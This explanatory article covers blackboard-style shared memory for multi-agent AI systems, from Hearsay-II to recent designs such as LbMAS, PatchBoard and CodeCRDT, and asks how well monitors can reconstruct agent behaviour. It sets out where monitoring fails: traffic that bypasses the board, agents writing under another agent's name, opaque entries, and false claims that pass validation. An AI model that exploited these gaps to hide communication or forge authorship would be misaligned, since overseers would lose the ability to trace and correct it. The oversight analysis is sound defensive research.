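# Shared blackboard memory in multi-agent AI systems and how far it can be monitored

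## What a shared blackboard is and what monitoring it means

A shared blackboard is a store that a system's designers provide so that several AI agents can exchange results, requests and plans. The agents read from it and write to it, either instead of sending each other messages or in addition to doing so. The design comes from speech-recognition research of the 1970s. Researchers have since revived it for groups of language models, partly in the hope that agents are easier to monitor when they communicate in one place.

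An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. The model receives a task and produces text, which may include calls to tools that search the web, run a program or book a meeting room. Ordinary software carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. At each step, the model can use only the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. Instructions, earlier steps and tool results all take up space in the window. The agent loses anything that drops out unless it is stored elsewhere and a later step brings it back.

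A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that interact. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a test environment for the safety and security of such systems, includes meeting scheduling as one of its cases. Each agent has preferences and data that the others can't see, so the agents have to communicate to find a good timetable.

Agents could communicate by direct messages. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten agents have 45 channels and fifty have 1,225. With a shared blackboard, ten agents need one store and ten connections to it, and someone who wants to follow the conversation has one place to look instead of 45. There is still as much to read if the agents have the same amount to tell each other, because the store then holds everything the 45 channels would have carried.

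Nakamura and colleagues chose a blackboard for Terrarium because they wanted a central way to inspect the agents' interactions. But if every agent reads the same board, each agent's context window fills with conversations that don't concern it, and performance can suffer even in models with long windows. Real designs may therefore use several boards, as Terrarium does, each for a subset of the agents.

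### Hearsay-II and the classical blackboard

Daniel Corkill gave the usual picture of a shared blackboard in the magazine AI Expert in 1991. Some specialists sit around a large blackboard with a problem written on it. The specialists have no set turns. Each one watches the board until it shows enough for her to add something, and her addition may be what another specialist was waiting for.

Hearsay-II gave the idea its working form. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed it from 1973 to 1976 with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A user asked a question aloud about a collection of computer-science abstracts, and the system, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, had to work out the question and query the collection. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) illustrates the difficulty with an example.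 If a listener can't distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", there are four candidate phrases: "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings". Knowledge of sounds alone can't settle which is right. Knowledge of grammar might, or knowledge of what people ask about abstracts, so the system needed a way to apply all of these to the same guess.

Its answer had three parts. The first was a set of knowledge sources, separate programs that each had one kind of knowledge. One cut the sound into segments, another proposed words from syllables, and another checked word sequences against the grammar. Every knowledge source had a condition, which specified what had to be on the blackboard before it could contribute, and an action, which specified what it then added or changed. The programs didn't call each other. Erman and Lesser (1978) write in *Hearsay-II*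 that no knowledge source had any information about which others existed, or how many.

The second part was the blackboard, which had seven levels, from lowest to highest: measurements of the sound, segments, syllables, words, word sequences, phrases, and the query for the document collection. Each entry was a hypothesis about a stretch of the recording. It had a level, a label such as the word FLYING or the syllable ING, a start and end time, and a credibility rating, and it was linked to the entries it was derived from.

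Often more than 200 contributions were possible at once, according to Erman and Lesser, and running them all would have overloaded the machine. So the third part was a scheduler. For each waiting action, it had a description of the entries that had triggered the action and the changes the action would probably make. It used these descriptions and the general state of the board to calculate priorities, ran the action with the highest one, and then recalculated. When the team dropped the priorities and ran every triggered source in rounds, the share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 29 to 48 percent, and processing took more than twice as long.

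Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues follow the 2.25-second spoken phrase "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through the whole system. The early sources turn the sound into segments, the segments into syllable classes, and those into 90 candidate words on the board. Four of the 90 are right (ARE, BY, AND, FELDMAN), but ANY and FEIGENBAUM are missing.

Another source looks for short runs of words that fit together and writes four: ARE at the start of the sentence, AND FELDMAN at the end, and two mistakes, EIGHT and SHAW AND MARVIN. The system then tries to extend ARE. The grammar allows 292 words after it, and a comparison with the sound rules out 277. Of the 15 left, REDDY has the highest rating, 85 out of 100. The correct word, ANY, gets 65. Neither rating is high enough for the scheduler to keep extending ARE, so it switches to the other end of the sentence, where 100 words could come before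 AND FELDMAN. Of these, FEIGENBAUM has the highest rating, 80.

From there the search works backwards. BY is already on the board because the word-proposing program put it there near the start. The grammar allows ten words before BY, including ANY, which is also on the board. The attempt to extend ARE put it there, with its poor rating, a dozen steps earlier. A source that joins phrases adds ANY to the front of BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN, detects that the same ANY also ends the phrase ARE ANY, and merges the two phrases. That completes the sentence, with a rating of 85. The system spends eleven more steps on rivals such as ARE REDDY CITED BY, without success, and accepts the sentence at step 38. At step 39 a final source turns it into a query.

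The episode with ANY illustrates the blackboard model. A program wrote an entry for one purpose, the entry looked unpromising, and a different program later needed it for another. Nobody had to decide in advance which program should receive the word.

In HWIM, a contemporary of Hearsay-II from the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, one component called another directly and passed it the data it needed. A new component had to use an existing data format, or developers had to add its format to every component that dealt with it. Hearsay-II's developers could add or remove a knowledge source with relatively little trouble, and they used about 40 in three years. The designers of a third system, at the Stanford Research Institute, preferred more central control because they thought purely indirect communication would waste "a large potential for mutual guidance" between sources.

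Hearsay-II, the blackboard system, was less accurate than HARPY, a rival from the same university with the same task and test data. In a test on 23 new sentences, Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong in 9 percent, which came close to DARPA's goals. HARPY got 5 percent wrong in the final comparison of 1976, with about a third of the computation. Both systems used the same programs to measure the sound and cut it into segments. But HARPY's builders had compiled its knowledge of grammar, pronunciation and the joins between words into a single network of 15,000 nodes, and a fairly simple search looked for the path that best matched the segments. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues concede that the flexibility of a system like theirs may no longer be worthwhile once somebody has a good specific method for a problem. So the original case for the blackboard was that it let researchers easily experiment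 with many kinds of uncertain knowledge. It didn't include oversight, apart from the programmers' debugging tools.

Other groups soon adapted the design to protein crystallography, image understanding and planning. Nii (1986) traced this history in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* and presented the model as an abstraction from many working examples. The word "blackboard" has covered a family of designs ever since. Nakamura and colleagues include several newer techniques in this family, including append-only event logs, stores that agents search by similarity of meaning, and the tuple spaces of the programming language Linda, where a program reads data by giving a template for it to match.

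### What does not count as a blackboard

Three other kinds of storage look similar.

A classic message queue holds each message until one recipient collects it, then deletes it. Entries on a blackboard remain after they are read, and any agent with access can read them again, in any order and for any purpose. Some modern queues blur this distinction by keeping every message in a permanent log for any number of readers. Nakamura and colleagues list these event logs as a form of blackboard.

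An agent's private memory also keeps entries for later use, but only by that agent. Most of the knowledge sources in Hearsay-II had private data. The word recogniser used its own sequential networks, and the program that looked for word sequences had a large table of which words may follow which. The developers' attempts to move such internal work onto the blackboard either failed or slowed the system intolerably. Language-model agents are similar, since most of what happens between two entries takes place inside one agent's context window and never reaches the blackboard.

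A database that agents only consult differs from a blackboard in how the agents use it, though the software may be identical. In Hearsay-II, the collection of abstracts was such a database. The knowledge sources didn't work out their guesses there, and the system queried it only after settling on a sentence. Once one agent writes something into a database and another reads it and acts on it, the database becomes a channel between them, even if its owners intended it for something else. Agents improvised message boards this way in two incidents in 2026.

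### Monitorability

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads a system's records and looks for unwanted behaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available records what the agents did and why. Hearsay-II had a component called the "blackboard monitor", but it had a different function, which was to detect changes on the board and queue the programs that those changes triggered.

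Each agent may have a transcript that records its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if the developers keep it, its reasoning. The blackboard may have a log of its entries. When agents send each other direct messages, a monitor has to piece together ten transcripts to reconstruct a conversation among ten agents. A blackboard records the conversation in one place, in a single order. But it contains only what the agents wrote there, and an agent's reasons for writing an entry will often appear only in its transcript, so a monitor who has just the blackboard may have to guess them.

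Whether a particular blackboard makes its agents monitorable comes down to five questions.

1. Does all communication pass through the store? Even in Hearsay-II some of it didn't. The word-proposing program kept a private list of candidates that it had not put on the board, and the program that checked predicted words searched that list directly. Erman and Lesser add that sources in the same module could share built-in data. Agents with web access or a common file system have many more ways around the board, and a perfect record of the board shows none of that traffic.

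2. Does the system record it? A store and a record of the store are different things. Knowledge sources in Hearsay-II could change existing entries, and when the complete sentence appeared in the example, one of them deactivated several dozen rivals. A monitor who looks at such a board afterwards sees its final state. What it held earlier, and who had read it by then, is lost unless something logged it at the time. Terrarium avoids part of the problem with an append-only board, on which agents can add entries but not erase them.

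3. Can a monitor trace each entry to an agent? The designers of Hearsay-II made the sources anonymous to one another on purpose, since this let them swap one program for another. Anonymity among contributors need not mean anonymity towards the people in charge, however. The published account of the Feigenbaum phrase names the program behind every step, which is fairly easy when a single scheduler runs known programs one at a time. It is harder when many agents run at once, and harder again if one of them has a motive to write under another's name.

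4. Can the monitor understand what the entries mean? On the word level of Hearsay-II an entry could carry one of 1,011 words and on the segment level one of 98 labels, each with a definition that the builders had fixed. Language-model agents write free text. That sounds like an improvement, since anyone can read English, but nobody has fixed in advance what the text may refer to. An entry such as "same approach as before, skip the check" is perfectly legible and tells an outsider very little.

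5. Does the monitor understand it in time? Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues could go through their 39 steps at leisure, because the worst outcome of a mistake was a wrong list of abstracts. An agent with tools can send an email or delete a file seconds after it reads an entry. If the monitor works out a day later what the entry meant, that may help to explain the damage, but it comes too late to prevent it.

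## How current AI agent systems share a blackboard

Blackboards for language-model agents keep the basic parts of Hearsay-II: contributors, a shared store, and something that decides which contributor acts next. They differ mainly in what makes that decision and in what an agent may do to entries already on the board. Both choices affect how much a monitor can read afterwards.

### LbMAS, one cycle at a time

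*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents LbMAS as the first blackboard system built from language models. LbMAS answers exam questions, from general knowledge to competition mathematics. For each question, a model makes up one to three suitable experts, each with a name and a short description. Five standard agents join them: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. The system randomly assigns each agent one of two freely downloadable models, Llama-3.1-70b or Qwen-2.5-72b.

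A cycle then runs like this:

1. The control unit, another language model, receives the question, the whole board and the list of agents. It returns the names of the agents that should write next.
2. The chosen agents run one after another. Each receives the whole board, and the system posts its output before the next agent runs. An expert posts ideas or a solution, and the planner posts a way to split up the problem.
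3. The critic lists entries that it judges wrong, with the name of the agent that wrote each one and an explanation of the error. Those agents then have to reconsider.
4. The conflict-resolver looks for entries that contradict each other and names the agents behind them. These agents discuss the matter in a private area of the board, and each posts a new entry in the public area.
5. The cleaner copies out any entry that it finds useless or redundant and explains why, and the system deletes the entry.
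6. The decider gives the final answer if the board contains enough for one. Otherwise it posts that it is waiting for more information, and the control unit reads the board again.

The control unit picks only the agents it considers useful, so an easy question may take a single round. If four rounds pass without an answer, every agent proposes one, and the system takes the proposal most similar to all the others.

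Language-model agents usually have a memory module that stores their earlier steps. Han and Zhang removed it from the agents in LbMAS, so an agent's only record of earlier rounds is the board, which includes its own entries. This makes monitoring easier, because a copy of the board at each step, plus the fixed prompts, would show nearly all the information the agents had. The agents also have no tools, so they cannot communicate outside the board.

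The cleaner undermines this somewhat, because the final board doesn't show what it deleted. Han and Zhang tested a version in which the cleaner only marked redundant entries instead of deleting them. Accuracy fell from 85.2 to 84.4 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from 54.0 to 53.5 on the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, and from 72.6 to 71.0 on the mathematics test MATH. They conclude that the board needs this kind of management. But the drop was only one question out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond and eight out of 500 on MATH, and differences this small may well be chance, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run. A designer could also hide an entry from the agents and still keep it in a log.

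Han and Zhang don't describe such a log. The entries carry their authors' names, since the critic and the conflict-resolver need them, and the cleaner has to copy a useless entry exactly before the system deletes it. Somebody who stored the cleaner's transcript could therefore recover the deleted text, but it would be harder to find what other agents had already concluded from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, describes this as a general weakness of shared stores, which typically keep no record of which later entries depend on a withdrawn one.

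LbMAS averaged 81.7 percent over six benchmarks. The best rival group of agents, the debate system ChatEval, averaged 80.6, and a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step averaged 80.1. The lead was wider on GPQA-Diamond, where LbMAS scored 54.0 and the single Qwen model 44.9. On MATH, the single model scored 76.4 and LbMAS 72.8, apparently because the weaker Llama model lowered the group's score. When Han and Zhang ran every agent on Qwen, LbMAS's MATH score rose to 78.6.

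They also counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. These are the figures for the 500 MATH questions:

| System | Total tokens (millions) | Of these, spent on finding a workflow | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPersona | 2.2 | none | 65.8 |
| LbMAS | 4.7 | none | 72.6 |
| GPTSwarm | 5.4 | 2.4 | 67.3 |
| ChatEval | 5.5 | none | 70.2 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 8.3 | none | 60.4 |
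| MaAS | 13.0 | 6.9 | 70.8 |
| AFlow | 16.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |

GPTSwarm, MaAS and AFlow first use example questions to search for a good arrangement of agents, and then reuse it. This one-off search accounts for almost all of AFlow's high token total. AFlow used about 2.1 million tokens to answer the questions, less than half of what LbMAS used, so its total would fall below that of LbMAS after about 2,800 questions of the same type. LbMAS is more token-efficient for someone whose questions keep changing.

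Most of LbMAS's token savings come from its control unit. When Han and Zhang removed the unit and let every agent decide for itself whether to respond to the blackboard, accuracy on MATH changed little, from 72.6 to 72.8 percent, but token use rose from 4.7 to 13.9 million.

### A blackboard on which agents volunteer

A control unit can choose agents well if it has information about what each one does best. This is harder when the agents hold different data and there is no full record of which agent holds what. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) built a system for this case, described in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. It receives a question and a "data lake", a large collection of loosely organised files, and must write a program that finds the right files and computes the answer.

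A model first sorts the files into clusters by name. In one test, it sorted 1,556 astronomy files into eight clusters. Each cluster gets a file agent, which looks at samples in advance and works out how to load and clean the data. One other agent can search the web. A main agent is responsible for the answer and may take up to ten actions, such as running code or posting a request on the board.

A request describes the data the main agent needs and isn't addressed to any particular helper. Every helper reads it and decides whether it can contribute. If it can, it posts the file locations, loading code, a data sample and advice to a separate response board. Only the main agent can read this board, because Salemi and colleagues wanted to keep the helpers from influencing each other. As a result, the helpers can't build on each other's entries as the programs in Hearsay-II did.

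Salemi and colleagues compared this blackboard system with a version in which the main agent assigns tasks to the same helpers by name. One question needed the ages of some patients and a particular protein score. With the blackboard, the system found the ages in one spreadsheet and the score in another, and correctly answered 60. With direct calls, it used a more general protein measure from a third spreadsheet and incorrectly answered 74.

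Letting agents volunteer raised the average score across three benchmarks from 24.0 to 28.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6 to 31.4 percent with Claude 4 Opus. The largest relative gain in overall score that Salemi and colleagues report, 57 percent, was with the weakest model they tested, Qwen3-Coder, which went from 5.0 to 7.9 percent.

The results for finding the right files were more mixed. Salemi and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a system misses files or picks wrong ones. The overall average rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.30 on legal questions and from 0.58 to 0.50 on wildfire questions. They also argue that the blackboard helps most with large data lakes, and cite a relative gain of 211 percent on the astronomy files. In their main table, however, the astronomy score rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent, which is a relative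 gain of 112 percent, and the astronomy set has only 12 questions.

Both versions took a little over two minutes per question, since the helpers on the blackboard work in parallel, but the blackboard version cost 1.8 times as much. The higher cost fits Han and Zhang's result without a control unit. When agents volunteer, every agent has to read a request before declining it.

Volunteering produces some records that are useful to a monitor. The main agent has to give a reason with each request, and each helper has to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, which include its name, whether it can help, and why or why not. A developer who stores these answers can find out why an agent stayed out of a task. With direct calls, there is no such record for agents that the main agent never called.

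The helper fills in its own name in these records, so the field shows only who the writer claims to be. The main agent's prompt includes an instruction to read the responses carefully "and trust them", so a wrong entry can pass straight into the final program. The board also leaves out what the file agents worked out about their files beforehand, except for what they include in a response.

An ordinary search algorithm can also choose which agent acts next. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one for programming contests. Its board holds the problem's constraints, strategy ideas, test cases that broke earlier drafts, and repair notes. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each node consists of a draft program and the state of the board. It favours branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In a 13-problem regional contest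 from 2025, ARIADNE solved three problems on the first submission and seven within five submissions, while the best rival solved one and five respectively. The tree is also a kind of record, because it links each draft to the board's contents at that point.

### A code repository that became a blackboard

Agents can end up with a blackboard that nobody designed. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a case at the consultancy Thoughtworks. Ten engineers spent four days in one room in Barcelona using coding agents to build a practice version of the system that airlines use when a plane breaks down or a crew member falls ill. All the agents worked in one repository, the version-controlled folder that holds a project's code.

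Having so many agents in one repository caused problems for the automatic builds, so the engineers told the agents to continually commit their work, merge everyone else's latest changes, and push the result. They had also told the agents to write plans, link them to numbered sections of the specification, and record their progress. The plans were files in the repository, so every agent soon received them under the new rule.

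One agent was working on the evaluator, which checks whether a recovery plan breaks any rules. Another was working on the search for good recovery plans, which depends on the evaluator. Each agent's work plan had a line about connecting the two parts. When one agent marked a line as in progress, the other saw the mark and left that line alone. When the first agent finished, the other could see that it was free to continue and read notes on how the first had done the work.

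Once the engineers noticed this behaviour, they began to use it. For instance, while someone was building a cost model, they told the agent working on the evaluator to watch the repository and integrate the cost model when it arrived, and it did. Edwards-Alexander's team later traced the behaviour to a single prompt, but he isn't convinced he could reliably reproduce it.

This makes such a group harder to monitor. A rule about build failures allowed the agents to communicate through the plan files, and someone listing the channels to monitor beforehand would probably have left those files out.

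The repository at least keeps a good log of writes. Git, the usual version-control software, stores every committed version of a file with a date and an author, so an engineer can reconstruct when a line of a plan changed from open to finished. But Git takes the author's name from a setting on the computer, so several agents on one engineer's machine may all commit under the engineer's name. Git also doesn't record which agent read a file. In Barcelona, one agent coordinated with another by reading its plan, and only the reader's transcript showed this.

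The constant commits overloaded the build system, so the engineers told the agents to push only larger, finished pieces of work, and the progress updates stopped. Edwards-Alexander now wants to keep the agents' communication out of version control altogether and has started building Talwrn, a separate blackboard for coding agents.

### What goes wrong when agents write at once

LbMAS runs its agents in turn, so their reads and writes don't collide. Collisions can happen when agents work at the same time, as the Barcelona agents did and as agents must for a group to be faster than one agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are really collisions of this sort, which database designers have studied for decades.

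Suppose agents A and B share a file of helper functions. Both read version 1. A makes one function faster while B fixes a bug in another. A saves its version, and then B saves version 1 plus the bug fix. B's save erases A's improvement, which is called a lost update, and neither agent gets an error message.

A stale read, in which an agent relies on data that has since changed, can cause errors even when no agent overwrites another's work. For example, agent A reads the helper file, sees a function called f_A, and starts to write a program that uses it. Meanwhile, agent B tidies up the file and renames the function func_A. A's program won't run because it calls the function by its old name, even though each agent did its own task correctly.

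Ordinary programs face the same hazards, but they usually leave only a brief gap between reading and writing. A language model's tool calls take milliseconds, but it may think for seconds or minutes between them, long enough for other agents to change the file several times. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system, CAID, that succeeded on 63.3 percent of its tasks when each agent had a separate working copy and the system checked the copies as it merged them. Without this isolation, the agents succeeded on 55.5 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for a single agent.

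In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to the same entry at once in a store that keeps only the latest version. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

An append-only board, like Terrarium's, prevents lost updates. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes a blind write, which replaces whatever was there before, from an append, which adds to it. If two agents both append, both entries survive. But stale reads remain possible, because an agent can still append a conclusion it drew from an outdated entry.

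To catch stale reads, the store has to track what each agent has read. Khan's S-Bus is a server that records which version of each entry an agent fetches. In his example, one agent switches a project's database description from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing code for PostgreSQL. When they try to save, the server rejects their work because the description has changed since they read it. They read it again and redo their work. A monitor could also use the server's read log.

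The log has gaps, though. In Khan's main test, only 26 percent of the entries an agent used in a given step were ones it had fetched in that step. Agents also use what they read earlier, but even when he counted the whole session, he estimated that the log could actually cover less than 70 percent of the entries used.

Khan also found a case in which preserving every contribution made the result worse. When several agents wrote one text together, a language model judged that every final text contradicted itself if the server kept all contributions, compared with 86 percent if later writes could erase earlier ones.

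*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) preserves simultaneous edits and is designed to keep agents from interfering with each other's work. It uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a technique from software that lets several people edit a document together. Each agent works on its own copy. The copies exchange edits, and a fixed rule puts the edits in order, so all copies end up identical. If two agents insert text at the same line, both insertions stay.

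One agent first writes the skeleton of a small web application, with a TODO marker wherever code is missing. Up to five agents then fill in the markers in parallel. Suppose A and B both see that the third marker is free:

1. A writes its name next to the marker, and B does the same at almost the same moment.
2. The copies exchange the two names, and the fixed rule selects the same winner in every copy, say B.
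3. Both agents wait 50 milliseconds and look at the marker again.
4. B finds its own name and starts to write code. A finds B's name and looks for another marker.

Pugachev proves that no two agents can win the same marker, provided the copies match by the time the agents check again. His measurements leave some doubt about whether they will. He reports that an update takes a median of 50 milliseconds to reach the other copies, and that 5 percent take longer than 200 milliseconds. If A checks before B's claim arrives, it can find its own name and start on the same code as B. Elsewhere he reports a time below 10 milliseconds for his test setup, which would make the wait more than long enough.

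He tested six programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times each with one agent at a time and 50 times each in parallel.

| Task | One at a time (s) | Parallel (s) | Change in time | Change in length of code | Change in time per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21% | −11% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7% | +10% | −15% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7% | −12% | +6% |
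| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29% | +98% | −35% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +36% | +82% | −25% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39% | +189% | −52% |

Parallel work was 13 percent slower on average. Pugachev points out that the parallel agents also wrote much more code on the three slowest tasks, and that they were faster per character on five of the six. He therefore attributes the delays mainly to the amount of code rather than to coordination. That is reasonable, but 82 percent more code doesn't help a user who asked for a timer unless the code is better, and it is unclear whether it was. The same model that wrote the programs also graded them, and no human checked the grades. It gave the parallel versions 25 percent more points for efficiency and 8 percent fewer for code quality.

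The copies always merged without error, but the merged program sometimes contained conflicting code. For example, two agents might declare the same variable, or one might expect a number where the other supplied text. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs by hand and estimates that 5 to 10 percent had such conflicts. In the same passage he gives 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate, so the actual frequency is unclear.

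CodeCRDT keeps an append-only audit trail of the agents' messages, ordered so that a reply never comes before the message it answers. The list of claims holds only one name per marker, so when two agents compete for a marker, the winner's name replaces the loser's and the list no longer shows that they competed. Pugachev doesn't describe any record of what an agent had seen of the document when it wrote. Without one, a monitor who finds two declarations of the same variable can't tell whether the second agent ignored the first declaration or hadn't received it yet.

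### PatchBoard and validated writes

In the systems above, an agent's output goes onto the board more or less unchanged. In *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent can only propose changes. An ordinary program, the kernel, checks each proposal against fixed rules and then applies or rejects it.

A model called the "Architect" runs once at the start and sets the rules. It reads the task and decides which fields the board has, what type of value each may hold, which agents take part, which fields each agent may read and write, and which changes to the board activate which agent. The kernel checks that this design is well formed before anything else happens.

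Suppose the board holds a list of claims, and a verifier agent wants to change the status of claim 4 from "unverified" to "supported". It sends a patch, a short list of edits in a standard format, each with the exact location of the field. The kernel then goes through five checks:

1. Is the patch correctly written, and does it use only permitted operations? Agents can add and replace values, but by default they can't delete.
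2. May this agent write to this field? A verifier may change a claim's status, for instance, while the agent that extracts claims may only add new ones.
3. Does the patch work on a temporary copy of the board? The verifier can include a test that the status is still "unverified". If another agent has changed it in the meantime, the test fails and so does the patch.
4. Does the changed copy still fit the design, with the right type of value in every field?
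5. Does the change respect any further rules that the Architect set for this task?

If the patch passes all five checks, the kernel makes the change on the real board. The third check protects against stale reads, but only for fields that the agent chose to test. In the published pseudocode, however, the kernel runs one agent at a time, much like the scheduler in Hearsay-II, so two agents would rarely conflict.

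Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one episode, the goal was to put a clean apple on the dining table. After washing the apple, the acting agent proposed putting it on the table, but the agent had not yet walked there. The verifier marked the move as impossible and requested a repair. The acting agent then walked to the table and put the apple down. The log kept the failed proposal, but no other agent could treat it as a completed action.

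PatchBoard solved 533 of 630 episodes, or 84.6 percent. Flock, another blackboard system, solved 61.6 percent, and a group of agents built with the LangGraph toolkit solved 30.8 percent. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per solved episode, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for the LangGraph group. Zhang and colleagues set up both rival groups themselves, so part of the gap may come from how well they did so. But they also ran a plain blackboard and one with structured entries on the same games, and both solved fewer episodes than PatchBoard.

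Part of the advantage came from limiting what each agent saw. The kernel gives each agent only the fields its role needs, up to a size limit. Zhang and colleagues got the best results with the smallest limit they tried, about 1,000 characters. When they removed this selection, the success rate fell about as much as when they removed the patches and the fixed design.

They then planted faults on purpose, 200 of each kind, and measured how often the fault ended up on the board:

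| Planted fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Write without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The zeros are what fixed checks in ordinary code should produce. The last row is more interesting because the kernel has no basis for rejecting a false claim that is correctly written, has the right type and comes from an agent with permission to make it. On a separate test with factual questions, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other two systems, and Flock made the fewest claims without evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that a log as tidy as theirs may give people false confidence in what it contains.

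It is nevertheless the most complete record of any system in this group. For each accepted patch, the kernel logs the agent, the event that activated it, the patch, and two hashes (short fingerprints computed from data), one of what the agent was shown and one of the board after the change. For each rejected patch, it logs which check failed and why. The kernel itself records each agent's identity, so an agent can't sign a patch with another agent's name, as it could on Salemi and colleagues' board. Anyone with the starting state and the log can replay every change in order without running the models again.

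If a false claim gets through, an auditor can find out which agent made it, when, and what information the agent had at the time. The log doesn't contain the agent's reasoning, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the agent misread its evidence or made the claim up.

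## Reading by address, by pattern and by content

PatchBoard can log what each agent saw because its kernel uses a fixed design to select the fields for every agent. On many other boards, the agents decide what to read. An agent can name an entry's location (access by address), give a template that entries have to fit (access by pattern), or describe what it wants and receive the entries closest in meaning (access by content). The type of access affects which agents can receive an entry and how easily a monitor can find that out afterwards.

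### Definitions

With access by address, the store is a table that holds one value for each key. An agent that reads key k gets the value at k, or an error if there is none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical blackboard for language models as a shared dictionary (a table of this kind), a database or a structured document. In its sample code, each entry has a value, an author, a time and a confidence rating, and if two agents' entries conflict, the store keeps the one with the higher confidence. Agents can also subscribe to a key and be notified when its value changes.

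With access by pattern, every entry is a row of fields (e₁, …, eₙ). The reader gives a template (t₁, …, tₙ), in which each field is either a value or a type. An entry matches if each eᵢ equals tᵢ where tᵢ is a value, and has type tᵢ where tᵢ is a type. The read returns all matching entries or, in some systems, just one.

Access by content needs some preparation. An embedding model, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, turns each entry into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It turns the reader's query into a vector e⃗ of the same length, here called q, and the store compares q with the vector e of each entry by their cosine similarity:

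cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products at each position, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The read returns the k entries with the highest scores, called the top k. The simplest search tool in *A-RAG* (2026), a system that lets an agent search documents, returns five passages unless the agent requests another number.

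Whether an entry matches a template does not depend on what else is in the store. A top-k search returns the k entries with the highest scores and sets no minimum score. It therefore returns k entries even when none of them is relevant, and it can leave out a highly relevant entry if k others score higher.

### Linda's tuple space

Access by pattern has its best-known form in Linda, a programming language for computers that consist of many processors without a common memory. David Gelernter (1985), in *Generative Communication in Linda*, calls the entries tuples and the shared store tuple space. A process, meaning a running program, has three operations on it:

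- out("P", 5, false) adds a tuple with these three values. The process then carries on immediately.
- in("P", i: integer, b: boolean) looks for a tuple that has "P" in first place, followed by an integer and a true-or-false value. It removes the tuple from the store and copies the two values into i and b.
- read("P", i: integer, b: boolean) does the same but leaves the tuple where it is.

Later accounts add a fourth operation, eval, which starts a new process. The 1985 paper uses out for this. If a program executes out("P", f(x)), the new tuple is itself a process that calculates f(x), and it becomes an ordinary tuple when the calculation finishes. Carriero and Gelernter (1986), in *The S/Net's Linda Kernel*, call this eval, but they plan to build it on top of out and do not include it in their own version. In Carriero and Gelernter's *Linda in Context* (1989), eval is one of Linda's four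 basic operations.

A template can fix any combination of fields. For example, in("P", i: integer, 15) may take the tuple ("P", 6, 15) but not ("P", 6, 12). Each fixed value has to be identical to the tuple's value in that field, so a Linda template can't express a condition such as "more than 10". Gelernter acknowledges that SR, another language of the time, was more general in this respect.

If nothing matches, the process waits until a matching tuple appears. This spares the programmer from writing code that checks repeatedly, but it makes small mistakes hard to notice. A process that requests an integer when it should have requested a character may wait forever, because Linda cannot distinguish a wrong template from a late tuple.

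If several tuples match, the process gets one of them, and the language doesn't specify which one. A program that needs all the matches therefore can't rely on repeated calls to read, since it may get the same tuple every time. *Conversational Concurrency* (Garnock-Jones, 2017), a doctoral thesis, describes later extensions that solve this. The copy-collect operation copies every match at once. LIME, a successor to Linda, has "reactions", which run code once for each matching tuple, including tuples that arrive later.

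Because `in` removes a tuple, only one process can get it. Gelernter uses this for shared values. In a checkers program, several processes might search for good moves in parallel and keep the best one so far in a tuple. To change it, a process takes the tuple out with `in` and puts a new one back with `out`. No other process can read or change the value in between, which prevents the lost updates that Khan produced with four agents. But if the process crashes before it puts the new tuple back, the value is lost, and any process that needs it keeps waiting. Garnock-Jones notes that the basic model doesn't tie the lifetime of a tuple to that of the process responsible for it.

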